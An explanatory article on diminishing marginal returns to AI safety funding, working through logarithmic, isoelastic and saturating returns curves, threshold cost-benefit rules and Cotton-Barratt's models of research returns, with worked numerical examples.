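# Diminishing marginal returns to AI safety funding and researcher effort

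## What diminishing returns means for spending on AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it aims to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody build a weapon capable of killing millions. Governments, philanthropists and AI companies pay for this work, and each has to decide how much to spend and on what.

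Returns diminish when each further unit of a resource achieves less than the unit before it, often because people do the cheap and effective things first. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011), a critique of American counterterrorism spending, gives the example of a highway department that puts up a warning sign at a dangerous bend before it rebuilds the road. Research may behave the same way. *The Law of Logarithmic Returns*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls this the mainstream view of research, though not a universal one, and argues that the decline often follows a logarithmic pattern. If this holds for AI safety, a million dollars added today removes less risk than a million did when the field was small, and the field's past achievements are a poor guide to what the next grant will achieve.

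### The work and its resources

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley recommend that the United States government fund AI safety work, including alignment, interpretability and governance. Alignment research tries to make sure that even very powerful systems do what people intend. Interpretability research studies the inner workings of neural networks so that people can supervise their training better. Governance work covers the norms, policies and institutions that steer how companies and states develop AI. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a post from the philanthropic adviser Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), groups grants under visibility, safeguards and capacity, so it also counts spending on building the field.

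The same experiment can serve both safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders can detect and count chips but have a harder time telling the two kinds of research apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability too. Both points make returns harder to measure. A company that counts ordinary product work as safety spending inflates the total and makes each dollar look less effective than it is. A safety project that speeds up capability research may add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

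The resources are money, researcher-years (one person working for one year) and compute (processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models). Commitments can be stated in any of these. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, for research on aligning superintelligent systems. Money is the most convenient common unit because it can buy the other two, but doing so takes time. A new researcher needs years of training, and a field's existing people and organisations can use only so much money well in a given year. This limit is called absorptive capacity.

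Inside an AI company, using more compute for safety research also leaves less for other work, a tradeoff that doesn't appear in a grant budget. Gan models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers, assuming a starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. More compute for safety then means either worse service for customers or stronger models arriving later.

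### Four quantities

Most of the analysis needs only these:

- p, the baseline risk, is the probability of catastrophe if nobody spends the resources in question.
- x is the total of resources spent, in whatever unit suits the case.
- e(x), the returns curve, is the fraction of the baseline risk that x removes. It equals 0 when the spending does nothing and 1 when it removes the risk entirely.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, usually in dollars.

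Spending x lowers the risk from p to p × (1 − e(x)), which reduces the expected loss by p × e(x) × L.

The value of p depends on which resources are in question. Gan's reference scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but it already includes the 5 percent of compute that goes to safety research. His baseline is therefore the risk without extra safety compute, which may differ a good deal from the risk with no safety research.

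A baseline risk estimate must also specify a period and an event. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Assuming independence, they combine these into a risk of at least 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if every decade is equally dangerous. The event must also match the loss it is multiplied by. Ord's 5 percent is the chance of the war itself, and he puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 1,000, so multiplying the 5 percent by the loss from human extinction overstates the expected loss fiftyfold.

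Any figure for e(x) rests on judgement, because nobody can rerun the century with and without a research programme. Shulman and Thornley suggest picturing a great many worlds, all consistent with present evidence about ours. If a package of measures cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents a catastrophe in one of every thousand such worlds.

### Average and marginal efficacy

Average efficacy is e(x) divided by x, the risk reduction per unit over the whole programme. Marginal efficacy is the slope of the returns curve, the risk reduction from the next unit. The invented figures below illustrate the difference, using a baseline risk of 10 percent and money in billions.

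| Total spent (x) | Share of baseline risk removed by the latest billion | Share removed in all, e(x) | Average efficacy per billion | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4% | 4% | 4% | 9.6% |
| $2 billion | 2% | 6% | 3% | 9.4% |
| $3 billion | 1% | 7% | 2.3% | 9.3% |

The table's percentages are shares of the original risk, not of the risk remaining after earlier spending. At $1 billion, the average reduction per billion equals the reduction from the latest billion. At $3 billion, the average is 2.3 percent, but the latest billion removed only 1 percent. The average is higher because it always includes the more effective first billion. If the halving continues, a fourth billion would remove 0.5 percent, but a funder who relied on the average would expect almost five times that.

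With constant returns, each billion spent would remove 4 percent of the risk and three billion would remove 12 percent, so average and marginal efficacy would be the same.

### Fractions of the risk and percentage points

In the table, spending $3 billion lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9.3 percent, a relative reduction of 7 percent and an absolute reduction of 0.7 percentage points. The absolute reduction is the baseline risk times the relative reduction, p × e(x), so if the baseline risk were 1 percent, the same 7 percent would amount to only 0.07 points. The benefit in dollars depends on the absolute reduction, while the returns curve shows the relative reduction.

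Writers describe reductions in risk both in percentage points and as a share of the existing risk, and the choice affects how ambitious a claim sounds. Shulman and Thornley estimate from the historical record that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has about a 1 percent chance of happening each year. They consider a cut of 0.2 points, or a fifth of that risk, easily achievable. They cautiously claim that their main proposal, a package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, would reduce the risk for the decade by 0.1 points, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Against the 1.85 percent baseline for all those sources together, 0.1 points is about 5 percent of the risk and 0.5 points is 27 percent, a much more ambitious claim than "half a percentage point" suggests.

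The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. In one of Gan's simulations, extra safety compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. In another, with a lower baseline risk, it lowers the probability from 25 to 14 percent. The first reduction is larger in percentage points (24 against 11) but smaller as a fraction of the baseline (32 percent against 44). Gan builds the scenario from risk judgements and does not offer the results as forecasts, but the arithmetic is general. His model uses the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. By the standard conversion between hazard and probability, the extra compute roughly halves the total hazard in both simulations. When the hazard starts high, though, half of it is still enough to cause a catastrophe much of the time. So e can depend on p, and an efficacy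 figure calculated at one baseline risk may not hold at another.

### The threshold rule

A measure that costs C is worth its cost if

p × e × L ≥ C,

which is the same as

p ≥ C / (e × L).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the smallest baseline risk at which the measure is worth its cost. For the first billion in the table, if the catastrophe would cost $600 billion, the threshold is 1 / (0.04 × 600), or about 4.2 percent. The rule is useful because a government can apply it without knowing p exactly, as long as it can judge whether p is above the threshold.

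Mueller and Stewart apply the rule to American homeland security spending, which they estimate rose by $75 billion a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assume, generously in their view, that the extra money removed 45 percent of the risk. If a typical successful attack does $100 million of damage, the extra spending pays for itself only if there would otherwise be at least $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667, such attacks a year. For attacks that cost $200 billion, their estimate for September 11, the break-even rate is close to one a year. For a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that causes $5 trillion in losses, it is one every thirty years.

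The calculation mistakenly mixes two baselines. Mueller and Stewart define the probability as the chance of an attack without the new measures. They also assume that older measures and public vigilance had already halved the risk, and that the new money raised the total reduction to 95 percent. Their 45 percent is therefore a share of the risk with no measures. Measured against the risk that remained when the new spending began, the reduction is 90 percent, and the first threshold falls from 1,667 attacks a year to about 833. Their conclusion still holds easily, but the same mistake could reverse the result in a closer case.

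The calculation for Shulman and Thornley's package gives the opposite result. They count only American deaths, value each life at $7 million (the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses) and discount heavily for delay. On these assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, and the package costs less than $400 billion. It would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points, or roughly 3 percent of their baseline.

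Leaving out e makes nearly any spending look justified. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. He then points out that this sum has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, compares a future with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain. It finds that even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to make the good outcome certain. That figure assumes the sacrifice removes all the risk (e = 1). The paper infers that present underinvestment in safety is "colossal", which may well be right, but that also depends on how much risk the money would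 remove.

If returns diminish, the efficacy e in this rule rises with the programme's spending, but less than proportionally. A threshold calculated from the efficacy of a small programme is therefore too low for a large one.

### The whole programme and the next dollar

A legislature voting on a programme as a single package compares its total benefit, p × e(x) × L, with its total cost. A funder deciding where to put another dollar needs to compare the slope of the returns curve at the field's current level of spending with the slope for other uses of the money.

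A cost-benefit test can give one answer for a whole programme and another for a single billion dollars within it. With a baseline risk of 10 percent and a loss of $600 billion, the three successive billions in the table avert expected losses of $2.4 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.6 billion. The programme passes because it averts $4.2 billion for $3 billion, but the last billion averts less than it costs, and stopping at two would raise the net gain from $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. If the loss is half as large, the programme averts $2.1 billion for $3 billion and fails, although its first billion still averts $1.2 billion and is worth spending. Mueller and Stewart likewise allow that their verdict on the total does not apply to every measure within it. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion of costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, so the fact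 that their whole package passes is very weak evidence about the AI portion.

The value of the next dollar also depends on what other people will do. Cotton-Barratt observes that the average value of research would be the right measure only if nobody could ever do the work later. More probably, somebody will, and extra money today brings the result forward. How much that helps with AI depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. A Global Priorities Project proposal for modeling the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety treats this timing as one of its main uncertainties. According to the proposal, direct safety work is better if human-level AI is near, and theory and field-building are better if it is further off.

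Marginal returns can differ between funders at the same time. Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas and organisations. The estimate comes from an organisation that is recruiting donors, and it compares two funders' next grants, so it doesn't show how fast returns are falling across the field.

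## The logarithmic model and the assumptions behind it

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total resources adds the same benefit. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, wrote that it tends to assume this about grantmaking by default. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a forum post on how funders model their returns, Coefficient Giving cites a model that Cotton-Barratt set out in a series of posts in 2014.

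The posts contain two separate arguments for the logarithmic model. The first is about a single problem of unknown difficulty, where the logarithm describes the funder's uncertainty. The second is about a field with many problems, where the logarithm describes what the work achieves. AI safety might fit either, and which one it fits affects what results a funder should expect for the money.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

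Cotton-Barratt starts with problems that need solving only once, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture (an old open question about prime numbers), building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody knows the cost of solving these problems even to the nearest factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner can estimate the cost.

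He assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D. Spending D in total solves the problem completely, and spending any less achieves nothing, so in hindsight the returns curve is a single step. Nobody knows D beforehand, so the expected return at each level of spending is the probability that D lies below that level. The curve of expected returns is smooth only because D is uncertain.

A funder with no idea of the difficulty wouldn't know whether to expect an answer in thousands or in billions of dollars. Their beliefs should then look the same at every scale, which makes them follow a power law. Once people have spent z without success, those beliefs become a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases. The chance that the next unit of spending solves the problem is

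α / z,

where α sets how thin the tail is. Cotton-Barratt credits this model to Fallenstein and Mennen, who proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. He finds α hard to choose from first principles. The distribution also treats the problem as certainly solvable, and some problems are not.

His alternative, the box model, needs only a lowest and a highest plausible difficulty, a and y. It spreads the probability evenly between them on a logarithmic scale, so D is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $1 billion and $10 billion. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

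ln(z/a) / ln(y/a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve, the chance that one more unit succeeds, is 1 / (z × ln(y/a)). Suppose the box runs from $1 million to $10 billion:

| Spent so far (z) | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds, judged before any work | The same chance, once everybody knows the work so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% | 1.09% | 1.45% |
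| $100 million | 50% | 0.109% | 0.217% |
| $1 billion | 75% | 0.011% | 0.043% |

Each doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the probability of success, whatever the starting level. In the third column, the value of another million falls tenfold each time the total rises tenfold. It falls more slowly in the last column, because failure rules out the easy cases and leaves more probability on the rest. The last column uses the formula 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), which applies only if people would have recognised a success.

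That formula also implies that, beyond about $3.7 billion in this example, the chance per million starts to rise again, and at $9 billion it is higher than it was at $1 billion. This happens because the box has a sharp right-hand edge. A funder who is certain that the answer costs at most $10 billion must believe at $9 billion that it is very close. Few people would be that certain about the upper limit, so the result is a reason to distrust the box near its edges. The Pareto version has no such edge, and its chance per million keeps falling as 1/z.

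Cotton-Barratt presents the box as a crude approximation. An even spread over every possible difficulty could not be a probability distribution, because the total would be infinite. Over the central range of his illustration, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two. He proposes using it only if no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than about 30 percent of the probability. The box in the table meets this test, with at most 25 percent in any tenfold range.

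The logarithmic model can fail at low or high levels of spending when something is known about a task's cost. If a predictable part of the task costs 1,000 units, nobody can succeed with less, and the total cost may well be just above 1,000. For example, doubling spending on making and distributing a vaccine for the whole world from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion may achieve a great deal. If a slow but reliable method would cost 100,000 units, the probability distribution for the required spending has a spike there, and extra money becomes more valuable as spending approaches that amount.

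### What the next dollar is worth

Because early money mostly brings a solution forward, Cotton-Barratt turns a chance of success into a benefit by comparing a dollar spent now with the same dollar spent later. Suppose a sole funder can spend an extra dollar this year or invest it for a year at interest rate i and spend it then. By the end of next year the total amount of research is the same either way. Spending now adds k/z to the chance of having the solution a year early. If a year's use of the solution is worth B, the extra dollar has an expected value of

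k × B / z.

The constant is

k = q / ln(y/z),

where q is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. (In the original this letter is p, which already stands for the baseline risk.) If a funder gives the problem a 50 percent chance of solution by the time spending reaches 100 times the present total, then k = 0.5 / 4.6, or about 0.11. Multiplying k by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, gives the chance that the next doubling succeeds, here 7.5 percent. A Pareto distribution with the same 50 percent chance gives α of about 0.15, so the choice between the two versions matters by less than a factor of 1.5.

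The funder should keep spending until k × B / z falls to the interest rate, i, at z = k × B / i. At 3 percent interest, with a 50 percent chance of success by the time spending reaches a thousand times its present level, the formula gives an optimal total of about 2.4 years' worth of the benefit. With a two-thirds chance by the time spending reaches a hundred times its present level, the total is nearly five years' worth. Cotton-Barratt rounds these to two and four.

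Most problems have other funders. For that case he assumes that their spending doesn't react to the extra dollar, an assumption he admits could fail in either direction: new work may attract money by showing that the area is promising, or drive it away by using up the best opportunities. Let total annual spending be R now and let it grow at a steady rate f. If the solution would have arrived in some future year, an extra dollar brings it forward by one dollar's share of that year's budget. Faster growth raises the yearly chance of success in proportion. It also shrinks, in the same proportion, the total head start that the dollar gives over all the years to come, because later budgets are larger. The growth rate therefore nearly cancels out, and the expected value of the dollar is approximately

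q × B / (R × ln(y/z)).

The extra dollar also frees a dollar later, when the problem no longer needs it, and that dollar can do some good elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt thinks this would rarely change the estimate by more than a factor of two for a problem worth working on.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Before Cotton-Barratt wrote, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours had been informally comparing causes by three factors. Scale is how much a solution would be worth, neglectedness is how little other people are spending, and tractability is how easy it is to make progress on the problem. These factors correspond to B, 1/z and k in k × B / z. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he takes the match as some evidence that it is robust.

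This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the marginal value on any returns curve can be written as the product of three such factors: the value of solving the whole problem, the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and the proportional increase that one dollar buys. The logarithmic model also assumes that the second factor stays about the same as total resources grow, so crowding reduces the value of a dollar only through the third factor, 1/z.

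The logarithm also limits how much tractability can vary. With q at 50 percent, k is 0.22 if success needs ten times the present spending, 0.11 if it needs a hundred times, 0.07 for a thousand times and 0.04 for a million times. Across this range, the guess about how much work remains changes by a factor of 100,000, but the answer changes only by a factor of six. A tenfold mistake about current spending or the benefit makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten. The amount of work remaining is the hardest of these to guess, so it helps that the answer is less sensitive to it.

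But the logarithm doesn't limit the other parts of k. One of these is θ, a factor Cotton-Barratt uses to correct for how far the real situation departs from the box. A perpetual motion machine has a tiny q because it is probably impossible. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but θ is close to zero because nobody is going to do it soon. Disagreements about AI alignment are often of this kind. Somebody who thinks the chance of a solution is 1 percent will value a dollar a fiftieth as much as somebody who thinks the chance is 50 percent, even if they agree on everything else. The claim that tractability matters less than scale or neglectedness only holds among problems that people might plausibly solve in the range of spending under discussion.

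### The fusion estimate

Cotton-Barratt tries the formula on research into nuclear fusion. He assumes current spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50 percent chance of success within 100 times the resources spent so far. The expected benefit per dollar is

(0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × 4.6) ≈ $22.

He concludes that society may be investing far too little in fusion and that a more careful calculation would be worthwhile. His inputs are rough. In a follow-up, *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, he explains that a quick search gave $1.5 billion for annual spending, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. He guessed that the benefit would be a little over 1 percent of the world economy.

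If success needed 10,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, the estimate would fall only to $11. Using the $1.5 billion in past spending that his search found would raise it to $72, and a benefit a tenth as large would reduce it to about $2. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to past spending and the size of the benefit, which enter the model directly, and researchers could at least measure the spending.

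The comments on the same post include an estimate for anti-ageing research that shows the pattern more clearly. The commenter assumed spending of $1 billion a year, a benefit of 250 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) and a 20 percent chance of success by the time spending reaches 300 times the historical total. This gives a cost of about $114 per life year. The commenter thought the multiple of 300 could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, which changes the cost only to between $46 and $184. But the commenter also allowed that the figure for current spending could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would put the cost anywhere from $11 to more than $1,100. An earlier estimate by the same person was a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable.

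*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* says the formula should be used for problems that people could at least plausibly solve within a decade or two. It also warns that doubling a budget doesn't double the number of equally talented people working on a problem, so resources should ideally be weighted for quality. A funder who counts only dollars will miss this source of diminishing returns, which comes on top of the logarithm.

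### A field of many problems

In the single-problem model, returns are smooth only on average over a funder's uncertainty. The second argument is meant to show that a whole field's actual returns can be roughly logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the field contains many one-off problems that are not too similar, and that their difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that the benefit of solving a problem has no significant correlation with its difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next biggest.

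A hypothetical example shows why returns can be logarithmic. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost 1 unit each to solve, ten that cost 10 and ten that cost 100, and that every solution is equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest problems will have spent 10 units after solving ten, 110 after twenty and 1,110 after thirty. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending therefore buys ten more solutions. This happens because most of the money spent at any point has gone to the hardest problems solved by then.

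Researchers don't always know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt considers three ways of choosing:

- Under difficulty-based selection they solve the easiest problem first, whatever its benefit.
- Under optimal selection they know both benefits and difficulties and take the best ratio of benefit to cost first. If difficulties vary much more widely than benefits, the ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, and the same argument gives a logarithmic range, though perhaps a different one.
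- Under naive selection they know nothing and divide their resources equally among all the unsolved problems at once.

Real researchers know something but not everything, so he expects their results to lie between the optimal and the naive cases.

Naive selection departs from the logarithm, and Cotton-Barratt's worked example shows by how much. A field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has difficulty 1 and each one after that is 1.05 times as hard as the last, so the hardest has difficulty 125. Solving all 100 takes 2,610 units. (He gives 2,484, which leaves out the last problem.) The table compares naive selection with solving the easiest problems first.

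| Total spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Cost of the next one | Problems solved, all in parallel | Cost of the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 10.9 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 49.6 | 58 | 33.9 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98.1 | 81 | 47.1 |

If researchers tackle the easiest problems first, the next solution takes 4.5 times as many resources after 1,000 units have been spent as after 200, close to the factor of five that the logarithm predicts. This amount doubles between 1,000 and 2,000 units, also as predicted. If researchers work on all the problems in parallel, it rises only by factors of about 3.9 and 1.4, so returns decline more slowly than the logarithm predicts. Parallel work solves far fewer problems in the first 200 units, but by then researchers have made progress on all the unsolved ones. As problems are solved, the same resources are also divided among fewer of them.

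The distortion shrinks when the problems vary more widely in difficulty. With 200 problems on the same pattern, marginal returns fall by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the factor of 2 in the logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the effect is common in practice, because fields that have had more work usually have more open questions. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a large mathematics project with a definite end, as a possible exception.

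He calls the result a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and finds data on research fields that seem to fit it.

### Whether AI safety fits

Unlike fusion research, safety research has a deadline, since a solution that arrives after the dangerous system is worth much less. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accounted for this when he applied his model to AI. He took the marginal chance of success to be proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work done before the solution is needed, including future work. If catastrophe has probability p without a solution and zero with one, the next dollar is worth p × L × k / x, where L is the loss from catastrophe and k is the constant of proportionality.

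Using the eventual total instead of past spending makes a large difference when a field is growing. Suppose people have spent $1 billion, will spend another $9 billion before the deadline, and are sure that $100 billion would be enough. Another $10 million has about a 0.2 percent chance of being decisive if judged by past spending alone, but only about a 0.02 percent chance if judged by the eventual total. A funder who calls AI safety neglected because little money has gone into it so far should also consider how much will be spent later.

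The post *How much does work in AI safety help the world* describes an online calculator that applies Cotton-Barratt's method to the decision to join the field. The user estimates the total risk from AI given the safety work that will happen anyway, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert, and the size of that community when risky systems arrive. With invented answers of 10 percent, 10 percent and 10,000 people, doubling the community removes one percentage point of risk, and on a logarithmic curve one more person lowers the risk by about 1.4 in a million. The method leaves out early researchers' influence on the field's direction, as well as work that has to happen in sequence, which extra people can't speed up. One reader thought that today's researchers would therefore matter more than the formula implies. Someone guessed in reply that the error was less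 than a factor of ten.

Using the average effect per person instead would overstate the effect of one more person. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objects that the post divides the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. The commenter expects 500 people to have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, and proposes a fixed reduction in risk each time the field doubles. On a logarithmic curve that starts at size a, the average effect per person in a field of size x is ln(x/a) times the marginal effect. If the curve starts at 10 people, a field of 500 has 85 percent of the chance that a field of 1,000 has, and the average at 1,000 is 4.6 times the effect of the last person.

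All of this assumes that people can solve some fraction of "AI safety". According to *ITN 201*, a guide to the pitfalls of the three-factor method, the method works best for narrow problems that people can picture solving, such as malaria. For broad or speculative problems, it can hide unwarranted optimism about how much of the problem anyone could realistically affect. AI safety is broad in this sense, because alignment, interpretability, governance and protection against people who misuse AI to build weapons all have different methods and obstacles.

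That variety supports the many-problem argument, which depends on there being separate problems that vary widely in difficulty. But the argument also depends on each solution's benefit being independent of the others, and in AI safety it often isn't. A good method for detecting deception in a model does little good if no company has to act on what it detects. When solutions complement each other like this, the early ones may achieve little on their own, and returns can rise for a while before they fall. Solutions can also be substitutes. If either of two safeguards would stop the same failure, the second adds less than the logarithmic model predicts.

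Returns also depend on how the benefit of solving a problem relates to its difficulty. In the invented field of thirty problems, suppose each harder group is worth half as much per problem as the one before. The three groups then yield 10, 5 and 2.5 units of benefit, and if the pattern continues, no amount of spending will bring the total above 20. If each harder group is instead worth twice as much per problem, the yields are 10, 20 and 40. Returns still diminish, because costs rise tenfold from group to group, but far more slowly than in the logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits. For AI, either pattern is conceivable. Basic testing and security may be cheap and prevent many failures, but if most of the risk comes from systems much stronger than today's, the most valuable problems may be the hardest to work on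 now.

### If alignment is one hard problem

If alignment is a single problem that accounts for most of the risk, as some people think, the benefits are far too unequal for the many-problem argument to apply. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model in such cases, or perhaps a hybrid.

The expected value of a dollar keeps the same form, so a funder who cares only about expected value may not need to change much, but the results they observe will be very different. In the many-problem field, every doubling of spending produces visible results, and researchers can measure how quickly those results diminish. With one decisive problem, spending shows no benefit until the total reaches D, and a long run of failure is as consistent with a problem that is nearly solved as with one that is nowhere close. Progress on smaller questions is a poor guide because, as Cotton-Barratt points out,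 one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty. In that case, a published record of solved safety problems would be weak evidence of how much risk the field has removed.

The correction for past failure also assumes that people would know if they had solved the problem. A mathematician can check a proof, but an alignment method that works on today's models may not work on a much stronger one, and the only full test could be the situation it is meant to make safe. Without a reliable test, researchers can't rule out the easy cases, and they may stop too early because they believe they have succeeded.

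The single-problem model also assumes wide uncertainty about D. The logarithm suits someone who finds it plausible that alignment is fairly easy and also plausible that it is extremely hard. Someone who believes that current methods will almost certainly be enough, or that no method can work in time, doesn't spread their beliefs over many orders of magnitude and so fails the 30 percent test. For them the logarithm is the wrong curve, and extra money is worth close to nothing.

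The logarithmic model also applies to a hybrid case in which half of the risk comes from one hard alignment problem and half from many smaller ones, and each half receives a fixed share of the money. Each half has a logarithmic curve, at least in expectation, so their sum does too, and its k is the average of their k values. Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the single large problem.

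### The beginning and end of a field

A logarithmic curve cannot describe a field from its first dollar, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the curve predicts early in a field's development and lower late in it.

In the 100-problem example, with the easiest problems first, doubling the total from 1 unit to 2 adds about one solution, but doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 14. The resources needed for another solution only double over the first 20 units, but would rise twentyfold under a strict logarithm. So a funder who applies the logarithm to a very young field will overestimate how fast the best opportunities are disappearing.

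At the other end, only six problems remain after 2,000 units, and funding beyond 2,610 units solves no more, but the logarithm predicts 14 more solutions between 2,000 and 4,000 units. Parallel work behaves differently here, since its returns hold up well until the problems run out and then stop abruptly.

The reduction in catastrophe risk also has a fixed limit, since e(x) can't exceed 1. If each doubling removed 5 percent of the original risk, removing all of it would take twenty doublings, or about a million times the starting resources, so the limit may not matter for a long time in a young field. It would matter much sooner if each doubling removed 20 percent, since five doublings, or 32 times the starting resources, would remove all the risk.

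## Other shapes the returns curve can take

Marginal returns can fall more slowly than they do on a logarithmic curve, or rise before they fall, and total returns can level off at a limit. The ratio of average to marginal efficacy is useful for comparing these curves, because a funder can at best learn the average from a field's record, and dividing that average by the ratio gives the value of the next dollar. The ratio is 1 when returns are constant and ln(x/a) on a logarithmic curve, where x is the field's current size and a is the size at which the curve starts.

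### Isoelastic returns

An isoelastic curve has a marginal efficacy of

c × x^(−η),

where c is a constant and η sets how fast returns fall. Doubling the total multiplies the value of the next dollar by 2^(−η). At η = 1 that value halves, and the curve is logarithmic. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2021 that it modelled GiveWell's returns with η at 0.375, so a doubling takes only 23 percent off the value of the next dollar.

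The forum post that traces Coefficient Giving's logarithmic default to Cotton-Barratt also explains where an isoelastic curve could come from. Suppose a funder ranks opportunities by v, the benefit per dollar, and funds the best first. If the opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, the amount x that the funder can spend before the benefit per dollar falls to v is proportional to v^(−1/η). Therefore v is proportional to x^(−η), which is the isoelastic curve. Halving the lowest v the funder accepts makes room for four times as much spending if η is 0.5, but only twice as much if η is 1.

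This derivation assumes that the funder can rank opportunities correctly. A funder who makes mistakes will pay for some weak projects early and some strong ones late, so the real curve starts lower and falls more slowly.

For η below 1, adding up the marginal efficacy from the first dollar gives

e(x) = c × x^(1−η) / (1−η),

and the ratio of average to marginal efficacy is 1/(1−η). That is 1.6 for η = 0.375, 2 for η = 0.5 and 10 for η = 0.9. The ratio doesn't depend on x, so a funder who trusts this curve can turn an average into a marginal value without knowing how far the field has come.

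Curves with η above 1 must start at some positive size a, as the logarithm must, and their ratio of average to marginal efficacy is ((x/a)^(η−1) − 1) / (η−1). For a field that has grown a hundredfold, this ratio is 99 with η = 2, compared with 4.6 on a logarithmic curve. With η = 2, the field's total achievement also approaches a limit, because later dollars add so little.

Cotton-Barratt discussed the derivation with its author in the comments, and at first thought they had assumed different distributions. His own was roughly log-uniform (equal weight on every tenfold range). A Pareto distribution seemed right to him when there are many ways to do a little good with money. He still leaned towards log-uniform for the difficulty of research breakthroughs, but allowed that opportunities to *fund* research might be different, since there could be "lots and lots of opportunities to fund mediocre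 research", especially once a funder advertises.

The author answered that Cotton-Barratt's own example was already a Pareto case. In his field of 100 equally valuable problems, a problem's cost-effectiveness is the inverse of its difficulty, so its cost is inversely proportional to its cost-effectiveness. Because the problems are also evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the money available at each level of cost-effectiveness falls with the square of that level, which is exactly the Pareto distribution with η = 1. Cotton-Barratt agreed, so their remaining disagreement was over the value of η, which the author did not claim to know for any real field.

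For AI safety, the point about mediocre research could lower η a lot, but only if mediocre research removes some risk. If a weak project removes none, paying for thousands of them raises x without changing e(x). Cotton-Barratt also suggested that where donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones are all about equally good. Returns could then be nearly constant over the next stretch of spending, whatever the shape of the whole curve.

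### A floor under the risk

Constant returns and isoelastic curves with η below 1 grow without limit, as the logarithm does, but they pass e(x) = 1 sooner. If the first $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk, constant returns would remove all of it at $100 billion, and an isoelastic curve with η = 0.5 would do so at $10 trillion. All of these curves can therefore only be approximations over a range.

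Jones uses a curve with the limit built in. In the notation used here, it is

e(x) = φ × (1 − exp(−αx)).

The parameter φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. This α is different from the α in the Pareto model of a single hard problem. As spending grows, the risk falls from p towards a floor of (1 − φ) × p.

On an exponential curve, each unit of spending removes the same share of the remaining removable risk. Repeated testing might work this way. If every round of tests finds 30 percent of the flaws that earlier rounds missed, the first four rounds find a cumulative 30, 51, 66 and 76 percent. The floor, which is the risk that spending cannot remove, would then come from flaws that no test can find or developers who never run the tests.

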